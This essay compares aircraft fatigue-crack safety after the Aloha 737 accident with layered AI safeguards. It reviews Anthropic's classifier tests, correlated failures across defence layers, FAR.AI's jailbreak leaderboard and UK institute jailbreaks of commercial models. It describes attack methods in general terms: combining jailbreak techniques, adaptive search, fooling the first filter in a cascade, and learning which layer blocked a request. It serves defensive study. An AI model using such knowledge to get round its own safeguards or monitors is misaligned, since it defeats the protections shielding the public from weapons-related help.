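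A 737's fuselage panels overlap by about three inches at a lap joint. On early aircraft, glue was supposed to carry the force of cabin pressure across the joint, with three rows of rivets as extra fastening. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review of the accident, the glue was difficult to apply properly. Some areas bonded badly or not at all, and moisture got in and caused corrosion. As the glue failed, the rivets took over the load. Their holes had been cut to a sharp edge so that the rivet heads would sit flush, and cracks formed at one hole after another.

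Boeing had expected fuselage skin to crack eventually and had designed for it. Bands attached to the skin, called tear straps, were meant to stop a running crack and turn it aside, so that a flap of skin would open and let the air out safely. The damage should have stayed within two frame spacings, or about 40 inches, according to *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a NASA abstract. The actual opening was more than five times as long. Several tests and the fleet's record had seemed to support the design, but Boeing had assumed a single crack running into sound metal.

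### Many small cracks in a row

Multiple-site damage is the engineering term for cracks at many points in the same structural element. Each crack may be too short to threaten the aircraft by itself, and is often too short for an inspector to find. But the intact metal between the fastener holes has to carry the load that the cracked parts have shed and stop any crack that starts to spread rapidly. When every hole has a crack, much less of that intact metal is left.

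Fracture mechanics shows why the end comes quickly. Take an endless row of equal cracks, each of length 2a, with their centres a distance W apart. In the formula for stress intensity in the F-111 case, the shape correction Y becomes:

Y = √[(W/πa) · tan(πa/W)]

When the cracks take up 40% of the row, Y is about 1.08. With the growth exponent m = 3 used earlier, each crack then grows about a quarter faster than it would alone. At 80%, Y is 1.57 and growth is nearly four times as fast. At 90%, growth is more than nine times as fast. The formula ignores the rivets and the curve of the fuselage, so it is only a rough guide to a real lap joint. But an engineer who measured one crack early and calculated its life as if it were alone would greatly overestimate how long the aircraft had.

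The cracks also had a shared cause. The holes were in the same strip of skin, had the same sharp edges, lay beside the same failing glue and went through the same pressure cycles. A crack at one hole was therefore a reason to expect cracks at its neighbours, but the design relied on those neighbours being sound. In a letter to Aloha, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, wrote that such damage tends to negate a fuselage's fail-safe capability. The NTSB (1989) concluded that numerous cracks along the joint had linked up quickly. A rule that a structure must survive one crack, with everything around it intact, cannot deal with many correlated cracks. ARI's calculation about AI safeguards that all fail to the same attacks rests on the same point.

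### The inspections that Aloha did carry out

A good inspection might still have prevented the accident. Boeing had told airlines to check all the lap joints, but the FAA's 1987 order required them to inspect only one pair, S-4 left and right. An FAA employee later testified that the agency had relied on statistics showing that those joints were the most likely to crack, and had also considered how much work a wider order would involve. The fuselage failed at a different joint, S-10 left. Aloha had previously found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s.

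Aloha's inspectors missed cracks even where they had orders to look. They checked the right-hand S-4 joint in November 1987 and repaired two places. After the accident, investigators examined the metal between the repairs and used fatigue marks on the fracture surfaces to work out how long five of the largest cracks had been during the inspection. These were between 0.09 and 0.13 inches long, and Aloha's eddy-current equipment reliably detected cracks longer than 0.08 inches. The airline's staff said they had used the equipment, but the maintenance records had no entry for the test, and the NTSB could not tell whether the staff had skipped it or done it badly.

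The NTSB was fairly sympathetic to the inspectors. The order required them to look closely at about 1,300 rivets, which they did from scaffolding or on top of the fuselage, sometimes with a rope tied to the hangar roof. Most of the work took place at night, with the aircraft due out again in the morning. The inspector who found the cracks that Aloha did repair had two hours of formal training in the technique.

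Aloha also allowed too many flights between heavy inspections. Fuselage cracks grow with each pressurisation, and Aloha's short island hops meant about three flights an hour, twice what Boeing had assumed. Aloha's inspection interval of 15,000 flying hours was shorter than the 20,000 Boeing recommended, but it allowed about 45,000 flights, compared with 30,000 under Boeing's plan.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. That is fair, but the problem extended beyond Aloha. After the accident, the FAA received reports of cracks from across the 737 fleet.

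### Widespread fatigue damage and the limit of validity

Regulators responded by defining widespread fatigue damage as a problem with the aircraft as a whole rather than with any one crack. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010), the rule that completed the response, defines it as cracks at multiple locations that are large and dense enough that the structure no longer has its required strength. The cracks may lie along one element, as in the Aloha accident, or in similar neighbouring elements such as adjacent frames. The FAA considers this damage certain in any aircraft that flies long enough without intervention.

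It also concluded that inspection could not reliably catch it, because the cracks start too small to detect and then join up too fast. Between 1988 and 2010 the FAA issued about 100 orders on such damage, roughly a quarter of them too urgent for public comment. Most began as inspection orders, and the FAA later had to widen the inspections or require modifications.

Some of the discoveries were lucky. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines technician working near a lap joint on a Boeing 727 noticed two small cracks, which turned out to be part of a 20-inch crack that was otherwise hidden. The aircraft had made 55,439 flights, fewer than the 60,000 for which Boeing had designed it. The FAA had already ordered inspections of that area, but they would not have applied to this aircraft for at least another year.

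The 2010 rule requires manufacturers to set a limit of validity for large airliners. This is the number of flights or flying hours up to which they have shown that widespread fatigue damage is unlikely, given the design and any required maintenance. The FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) explains the procedure:

1. The manufacturer proposes a limit.
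2. It identifies the structures prone to this kind of damage, such as long rows of identical fasteners under similar stress.
3. For each one, unless existing data already show that the damage will not occur in time, it estimates when half the fleet would develop it without intervention.
4. If that could happen too early, the manufacturer specifies inspections, modifications or replacements, or it lowers the limit.

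An airline must stop flying an aircraft that reaches its limit, even if inspectors have found no cracks in it. Extending the limit requires new evidence, which will probably include a full-scale fatigue test and may take about four years to produce. Until a new type's fatigue test is finished, no aircraft of that type may make more than half as many flights as the test specimen has simulated.

The US Air Force takes a similar position. MIL-STD-1530C, the revision before the 2016 one, calls for inspections until the estimated onset of widespread fatigue damage and warns that from then on they "are no longer sufficient to protect safety".

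Some airlines thought the civil rule unnecessary. American Airlines and others pointed out that no catastrophic accident since Aloha was directly attributable to widespread fatigue damage, and that several ageing-aircraft programmes already existed. The FAA replied that those programmes could not detect such damage reliably and that many aircraft had already outlived their original design goals. The FAA's estimates suggest that the rule would have a modest effect. Some manufacturers planned to set their limits 33% to 180% above the design goal, and the FAA expected the rule to retire only one aircraft over 20 years.

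### The record since Aloha

The airlines had a point about their own record. Most of the airliner cases that the FAA lists between 1988 and 2010 were cracks found on the ground, and two were sudden losses of cabin pressure, on a Lockheed L-1011 in 1995 and a DC-9 in 2003. Three old firefighting aircraft lost wings to fatigue, in 1994 and 2002, killing all eight crew members. For airliners the revised approach seems to have worked well. The limit of validity didn't exist in those years, so the credit belongs mainly to the earlier inspection programmes and repair orders, with some help from luck. Engineers could also correct known weaknesses one at a time and expect each correction to last, because nobody deliberately directs loads at an aircraft's weak points.

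Serious failures have still occurred. In 2002 a China Airlines Boeing 747 broke up over the Taiwan Strait. Investigators traced the most probable cause to a 22-year-old repair. Mechanics had left scratches in the skin, and cracks had grown from them at multiple sites. The FAA's 2010 rule would not have required an evaluation of most such repairs and left them to other programmes.

In November 2025 an engine came off a UPS MD-11 freighter during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing had recommended a closer inspection of bearings inside the engine mount years earlier, but UPS never required it. The bearings are hard to examine without removing the engine. UPS says that Boeing wrongly told operators a failed bearing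 would not endanger the flight. At hearings in May 2026, officials from Boeing and the FAA acknowledged that they had not realised a bearing failure could break the lugs holding the engine to the wing. As at Lusaka, the engineers had misjudged what would happen after the first part failed.

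## Layered classifiers on Claude: do several barriers act as redundant load paths?

Anthropic uses several barriers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It intends each barrier to catch misuse that got past the one before, much as Boeing meant the middle chord of the 707's tailplane to hold if the top one broke. The central barrier is a set of classifiers, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of them. The Lusaka and Aloha accidents raise the question of whether one cause can defeat all the barriers.

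### From a written list to two classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same work, gives the example of recipes for mustard, which are allowed, and for mustard gas, which are not. The permitted half of the list teaches the classifiers to leave ordinary chemistry alone. Anthropic turns the list into training data in four steps:

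1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model generates further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless text and trains the classifiers on the whole collection.

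The first version had two classifiers, both adapted from Claude models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. The two classifiers overlap on purpose, as the input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a code that the output classifier couldn't read.

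The constitution is the closest thing in AI to the FAA's list of critical structure, because it lists the content where a failure would matter most, though it can't list the prompts that will cause the failure. It is also a shared cause of failure, because any category it omits is missing from the training data of both classifiers.

### The bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. It told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that would get ten forbidden questions answered. An answer qualified if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at about 4,700 hours, or a little over 3,000 at the low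 end of their estimate. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, though nine contained more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained more than five.

Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because a technique that gets answers to only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues reason that building a weapon takes many steps. At their figure of a 60% chance of a detailed answer per step, an attacker has only a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps. They acknowledge that this assumes the steps are independent. That assumption is doubtful, because a technique that has worked on one question is more likely to work on the next.

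One reported jailbreak seemed completely successful until investigators found a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Training the classifier further would not have prevented this. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it far too strict to sell.

To measure what each layer contributed, the researchers ran a random sample of the participants' prompts against different configurations of safeguards. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had often changed the meaning of a question while disguising it. Adding safety training reduced the figure to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks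 that had got past everything else. These results don't show whether the two classifiers tend to miss the same attacks. Determining that would require a figure for the output classifier working alone.

Anthropic then trained classifiers that needed less compute and had a longer list of permitted content. Adding them cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% with safety training alone to 4.4%. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, though the sample was too small to rule out chance, and the compute needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

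In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The system held for five days. Over the last two, four participants got it to answer all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four needed an average of 50 hours each, and none took less than 33.

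The demonstration was in some ways easier for attackers than real life, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, they found a universal jailbreak in roughly the same number of hours that bounty participants had spent without finding one.

### What the 2026 version changed

Further testing exposed a weakness in using two separate classifiers. Each checked only one side of the conversation, and in some attacks the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the prompt. Testers found serious flaws in the single classifier less than half as often as in the pair, but it cost 50% more to run.

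To save compute, the researchers screen exchanges with a simpler filter first. In the final version, this filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to the intermediate numbers that Claude computes while it writes. The probe checks every exchange and forwards about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then blocks an exchange if a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores is too high.

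In this arrangement, called a cascade, the larger classifier sees only the exchanges that the probe forwards, so an attacker who fools the probe gets past both. The larger classifier is therefore not a redundant load path like a spare spar chord, which takes up the load when the main one breaks. The designers compensate by making the probe oversensitive, and it forwards roughly a hundred exchanges for every one that the system finally refuses.

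The table compares the four versions Anthropic tested. A technique counts as a serious flaw if it got more than five of the eight test questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Serious flaws found | Attack queries | Flaws per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
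| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the last result as no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, and calls it a first for Anthropic's method. But the 2025 bounty had also produced none, although the prototype achieved this by refusing nearly half of all traffic.

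The last row is based on a single flaw. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The new version is probably better than the original, but the test was too small to be sure, and it can't distinguish between the last three rows.

The result also depends on who is looking for jailbreaks. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute announced its automated attack method in February 2026, the month after Anthropic published the final version's results.

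### The layers behind the classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report starts from an assumption close to the Air Force's, which is that new vulnerabilities will emerge. The report describes several measures besides the classifiers:

- **Offline monitoring.** More powerful classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks. They can be slower and more thorough because no user is waiting.
- **Account checks.** Some customers have a legitimate need for answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic vets them by hand before exempting them.
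- **Threat intelligence.** Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen login credentials, especially those of exempt customers.
- **A standing bounty.** Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.
- **Repair.** Anthropic expects that it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days.

Account checks can keep an attacker out, although for an exempt customer they replace a barrier rather than add one. The monitoring, the contractors and the bounty help Anthropic find and fix breaks, so they are inspections rather than load paths. Anthropic also runs its monitoring over the bounty's traffic to see how well the monitoring identifies people who got past the defences, much as engineers test inspectors with cracked specimens.

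Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10–20% of days. Those days resemble the FAA's "period of unrepaired use", except that a fail-safe wing with a broken member still carries its required load, while an attacker with a working jailbreak gets answers straight away. Anthropic relies on the judgement that building a weapon would take dozens of queries over weeks or months, and it concedes that protection is weaker where a little help would be enough.

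In the report, Anthropic also admits that the classifiers in the public demonstration were not the ones it deployed, which are smaller and have a lower target false-alarm rate. To address this difference, Anthropic replayed successful attacks from an earlier bounty. The new system blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the system that had survived the 2025 bounty. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new system.

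### What a second layer is worth

Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but rarely have them in the same place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form of ARI's calculation for independent layers, where m_i is the chance that layer i misses an attack and P is the chance that the attack gets through all of them:

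P = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_n

Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01%. Reliability engineers correct for shared causes with a beta factor, β, the fraction of each layer's failures that hit every layer at once. For n layers with the same miss rate m:

P = βm + [(1 − β)m]^n

If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and a tenth of those misses share a cause, about 0.11% of attacks get past both: 0.1% from the shared cause and 0.0081% from independent misses. That is roughly ten times the 0.01% that independence predicts, and further layers barely reduce it.

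| Layers, each missing 1% | Missed if independent | Missed if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

The total failure probability can't fall below βm, however many layers a developer adds. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example equivalent to ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time, in which case all ten fail together once in ten billion. A beta factor of 10% would raise that to once in a hundred.

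An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a request can sometimes defeat the layers one at a time, so designers try to hide which layer it was, for example by giving the same refusal in every case.

### Twenty-seven programs and their shared mistakes

Critical computer systems sometimes run several separately written programs for the same task and take the majority answer, in the hope that their bugs differ. In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether bugs in such programs do differ, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once the programs had passed an acceptance test of 200 cases, Knight and Leveson ran them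 all on the same million random cases.

The programs were excellent individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of all the faults involved more than one program, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of these shared faults.

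Redundancy still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that the average program failed about 700 times in the million cases, while the average pair failed together about 13 times. Adding a second program therefore made failure about 50 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the average pair would have failed together less than once, making failure nearly 2,000 times rarer.

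Knight and Leveson suggest that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder, and that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Both explanations probably apply to classifiers, because developers keep training out the failures that testers find most easily. Knight and Leveson also mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They point out that hardware designers look for such shared weaknesses and change the design to remove them, rather than trusting separate development to produce variety.

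It is also hard for a developer to show that layers are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. Classifiers don't need to be as reliable, but they would still take a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that two layers together miss fewer than one attack in 10,000, a tester would have to run about 30,000 representative attacks and have none succeed. Because attackers keep inventing new attacks, it is hard to say what counts as representative.

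### Do language models fail on the same inputs?

Classifiers built on language models probably have more in common than those students did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1984 experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents running 23 different models. The programs again shared many failures. The paper also cites Nogueira and colleagues, who took a majority vote among five AI-written programs and got less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given.

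Buying the second layer from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on benchmark questions they both missed. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an underlying design. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so improving each layer could make the layers more similar.

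*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training text, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as causes. These correlations are less alarming than they look because the study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

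A model's inputs also affect which errors it shares with other models. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained eight models on housing data and withheld a different variable from each. The models made much the same errors when the variables they still shared were highly predictive. Two filters that read the same conversation also share inputs, so they may make similar errors.

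Anthropic's probe reads Claude's internal numbers instead of the text. On about 7,000 attack exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with an external classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining two external classifiers brought only a modest gain. The probe was trained on much the same examples as the others, with labels from another Claude classifier, so the benefit seems to have come from using a different kind of evidence, which is close to what Knight and Leveson recommended.

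*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes the most direct measurement, a study of seven defences stacked around one open-weight model. The researchers could compare 15 pairs of defences, and in every pair the misses were positively correlated, with coefficients (φ) between 0.30 and 0.75. More attacks got through the whole stack than multiplication predicted. For two layers with the same miss rate, the joint rate is:

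P = m² + φm(1 − m)

If each layer misses 1% of attacks (m), both layers miss 0.31% when the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.30, and 0.75% when it is 0.75. If Anthropic's layers were this closely correlated, a second layer would stop only a quarter to two-thirds of what the first one missed. This estimate may be too pessimistic for a commercial system, since the study covers one model and one attacker.

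Almost all of the correlation across the stack disappeared when the researchers compared only attacks of similar difficulty. The defences apparently shared few specific weaknesses, and the same attacks were hard for all of them to stop. This matches Knight and Leveson's first explanation. It is little reassurance to a defender, because a determined attacker looks for attacks that are hard to stop.

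### Testing defences in combination

Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations more systematically in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, kept five representative attacks, and measured how far each combination of defences reduced the number of harmful goals that the attacks achieved. Two filters on the model's output reduced it by 67.0% and 70.8% separately and by 83.7% together, compared with about 90.4% if they had been independent. Adding a third filter, which reduced it by 67.2% alone, raised the total to 86.7%, compared with 96.8% under independence. With all three filters in place, the attacks achieved about four times as many harmful goals as independence would predict.

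That comparison is rough because Luo and Han count a goal as achieved if any of several attempts succeeds, so the product rule would fail even if the filters were independent. The returns still clearly diminish, since a fourth output filter added less than one percentage point.

Putting defences at different stages worked better. Two input filters achieved 82.3% alone and 94.6% when combined with the first two output filters. The strongest recommended combination also modifies the user's prompt and reached 97.4%. On two newer small models, it stopped most or all of the attacks that would otherwise have worked: 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

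Each of these attacks used a single prompt. Luo and Han chose them for their success against undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences. They also left out the strongest commercial models, because those stopped nearly every attack in pilot runs and left little to measure. The figures are therefore useful for comparing combinations, but a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these attacks did.

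### False alarms as extra weight

An extra classifier adds computation, delay and refusals of harmless requests, much as a spare structural member adds weight to an aircraft even when nothing breaks. Luo and Han's strongest combination needed filters with 43 billion parameters in total, added about two seconds to each response and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 9.2%. On the two newer models, quality hardly changed, but the defences rejected about 8% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. A much lighter pair of input filters rejected 1.2% of those prompts, added no delay and reduced attacks by 86.7% in the main tests.

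Anthropic has sharply reduced both the computing its classifiers add and the share of traffic they refuse. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1% and reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. Anthropic's later re-creation of the two-classifier system refused 0.073%, and compared with that figure, refusals fell by about a third.

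Even 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and refusals are more common on some topics than others. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, when used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Averages over all traffic don't show this, because most users never ask about chemistry.

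The number of false alarms also depends on how a developer combines the layers. Luo and Han let any filter block a request, so each new filter adds its own false alarms. Anthropic averages the scores of its probe and its larger classifier, so a slightly high score from one on a harmless exchange may not cause a refusal if the other's score is low. But averaging can also let a harmful exchange through if one classifier flags it with low confidence and the other scores it as harmless.

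## Four models under the same attacks: what changes when the attacker chooses the load

The tests of Claude's classifiers covered only one developer's safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of four flagship models under the same attacks: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Two of them withstood every attack, and breaking each of the other two cost less than $300. FAR.AI drew some of its attacks at random and let an expert choose the rest, so the comparison is a fair test of the most obvious objection to borrowing from aviation, which is that attackers, unlike gusts, look for cracks.

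### How FAR.AI ran the comparison

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The toolkit can combine these in more than 100 million ways, so FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

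FAR.AI tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions with no stated purpose, and the other half made the harmful purpose clear. FAR.AI counts a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one field. To save money, it ran the full set only on combinations that had passed two smaller trials.

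Three automated graders judged whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful content. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, the graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those misses are spread evenly, a combination that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar. FAR.AI's counts are therefore probably too low. The human-checked sample contained no successful attack on an OpenAI or Anthropic model, so the graders' miss rate on those models is unknown.

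### What random search and an expert found

| Model | Requests answered without any jailbreak, in ten tries each | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
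| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

For the two models that withstood the attacks, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its toolkit would need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That figure reflects the size of FAR.AI's search more than the strength of either model. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for biological weapons on Grok and Gemini, where random search also found nothing. If 1,000 random draws produce no success, the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, about 300,000 of the toolkit's 100 million combinations could still be working jailbreaks.

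Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also withstood all 1,500 combinations. Newer models aren't always safer, though. The expert's list produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields Grok 4.5 did the same as its predecessor or worse. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not*, from F5 Labs, a security company with its own leaderboard, gives Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.20, down from 70.28 for Grok 4.3.

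Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder, attributes the better results in biology to developers having started there, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview. He thinks they did so because their voluntary commitments focused on biology, and that safeguards take about a year to develop. Harmful biology is also easier to separate from legitimate biology than harmful chemistry is from legitimate chemistry.

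FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must resist, across the five fields, every reliable jailbreak that people already know or could readily find by combining the listed techniques. FAR.AI considers this a low bar because several developers already use, and have publicly described, defences that meet it. It recommends separate filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and probes on its internal signals. Gleave would start with monitoring the reasoning, because even a jailbroken model usually writes down the harmful thing it is about to do. He is warier of probes, which he thinks can make several defences fail together by tying them to the same internal signals. Anthropic, however, found that a probe and an external classifier made fairly different errors, which suggests otherwise.

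The leaderboard doesn't measure how the safeguards behind the strong results affect ordinary users. Fable 5's outer safeguards blocked all 360 undisguised requests before the model began to answer, which is impressive, but a very wide safety margin also catches innocent questions. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system classified it as a biology question and switched him to an older model.

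### Random loads and chosen loads

Gusts follow measured statistics, so a failure rate under ordinary conditions predicts something useful about an aircraft's next flight. It predicts much less about a model under attack, because the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

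P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker who makes 3,000 attempts against a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the safeguard could fail no more than about once in 58,000 attempts. Searches involving thousands of attempts are routine. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how a team at the UK AI Security Institute sent thousands of automated prompts to a model until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture at home.

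Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Resending a prompt that the model reliably refuses will keep failing, however large n is. But an attacker who knows what tends to work will need far fewer attempts than the formula predicts from a random sample.

On Gemini, FAR.AI found that 1.8% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, so an attacker drawing at random would need about 165 draws for a 95% chance of finding one. An attacker drawing from the expert's list, 46% of which were universal jailbreaks, would need five. On Grok, the attacker would need about 46 random draws, or two or three from the expert's list. The expert had not tuned the list to any particular model.

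The models' responses to ordinary requests gave almost no sign of this. Without a jailbreak, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered only one of the 360 requests, even with ten tries at each, so a developer who judged them by that test would have rated them equally safe. Yet the expert's list contained 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Random testing still helped locate the weak places. Across the five fields on Grok and Gemini, random attacks and the expert's attacks nearly always did best in the same ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively. Developers of weak models can therefore find many of their problems through random testing, with little effort, but this approach doesn't help with models on which random testing finds nothing.

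### What stronger testers found

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's response to adjust the next attempt, because running them against every request would have cost too much. A serious attacker would use them, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

This omission matters for GPT-5.5, which withstood all of FAR.AI's combinations even though the UK AI Security Institute had already found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. FAR.AI may therefore have tested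 a stronger system than the one the institute jailbroke.

The institute also jailbroke GPT-5.6 before its release. Penligent, a security company summarising OpenAI's documentation, writes that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full hacking ability. OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by a FAR.AI researcher, also mentions a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

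Results for Fable 5 depended heavily on the tester. In a public bug bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular, simpler tasks but no universal one, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days, according to CNAS. *A Red Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories. Fixed disguises hardly worked. The strongest adaptive search did not produce a universal jailbreak, but it succeeded on 6.1% of the requests to Fable 5 (nearly 480) and 11.5% of those to Opus 4.8.

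The institute's times probably understate how long an outsider would need. For an earlier test of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models without some guardrails, its internal policies and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some safeguards so that the institute could attack others separately. A criminal would have none of this help. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks against the strongest models. He says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for models whose weights anyone can download.

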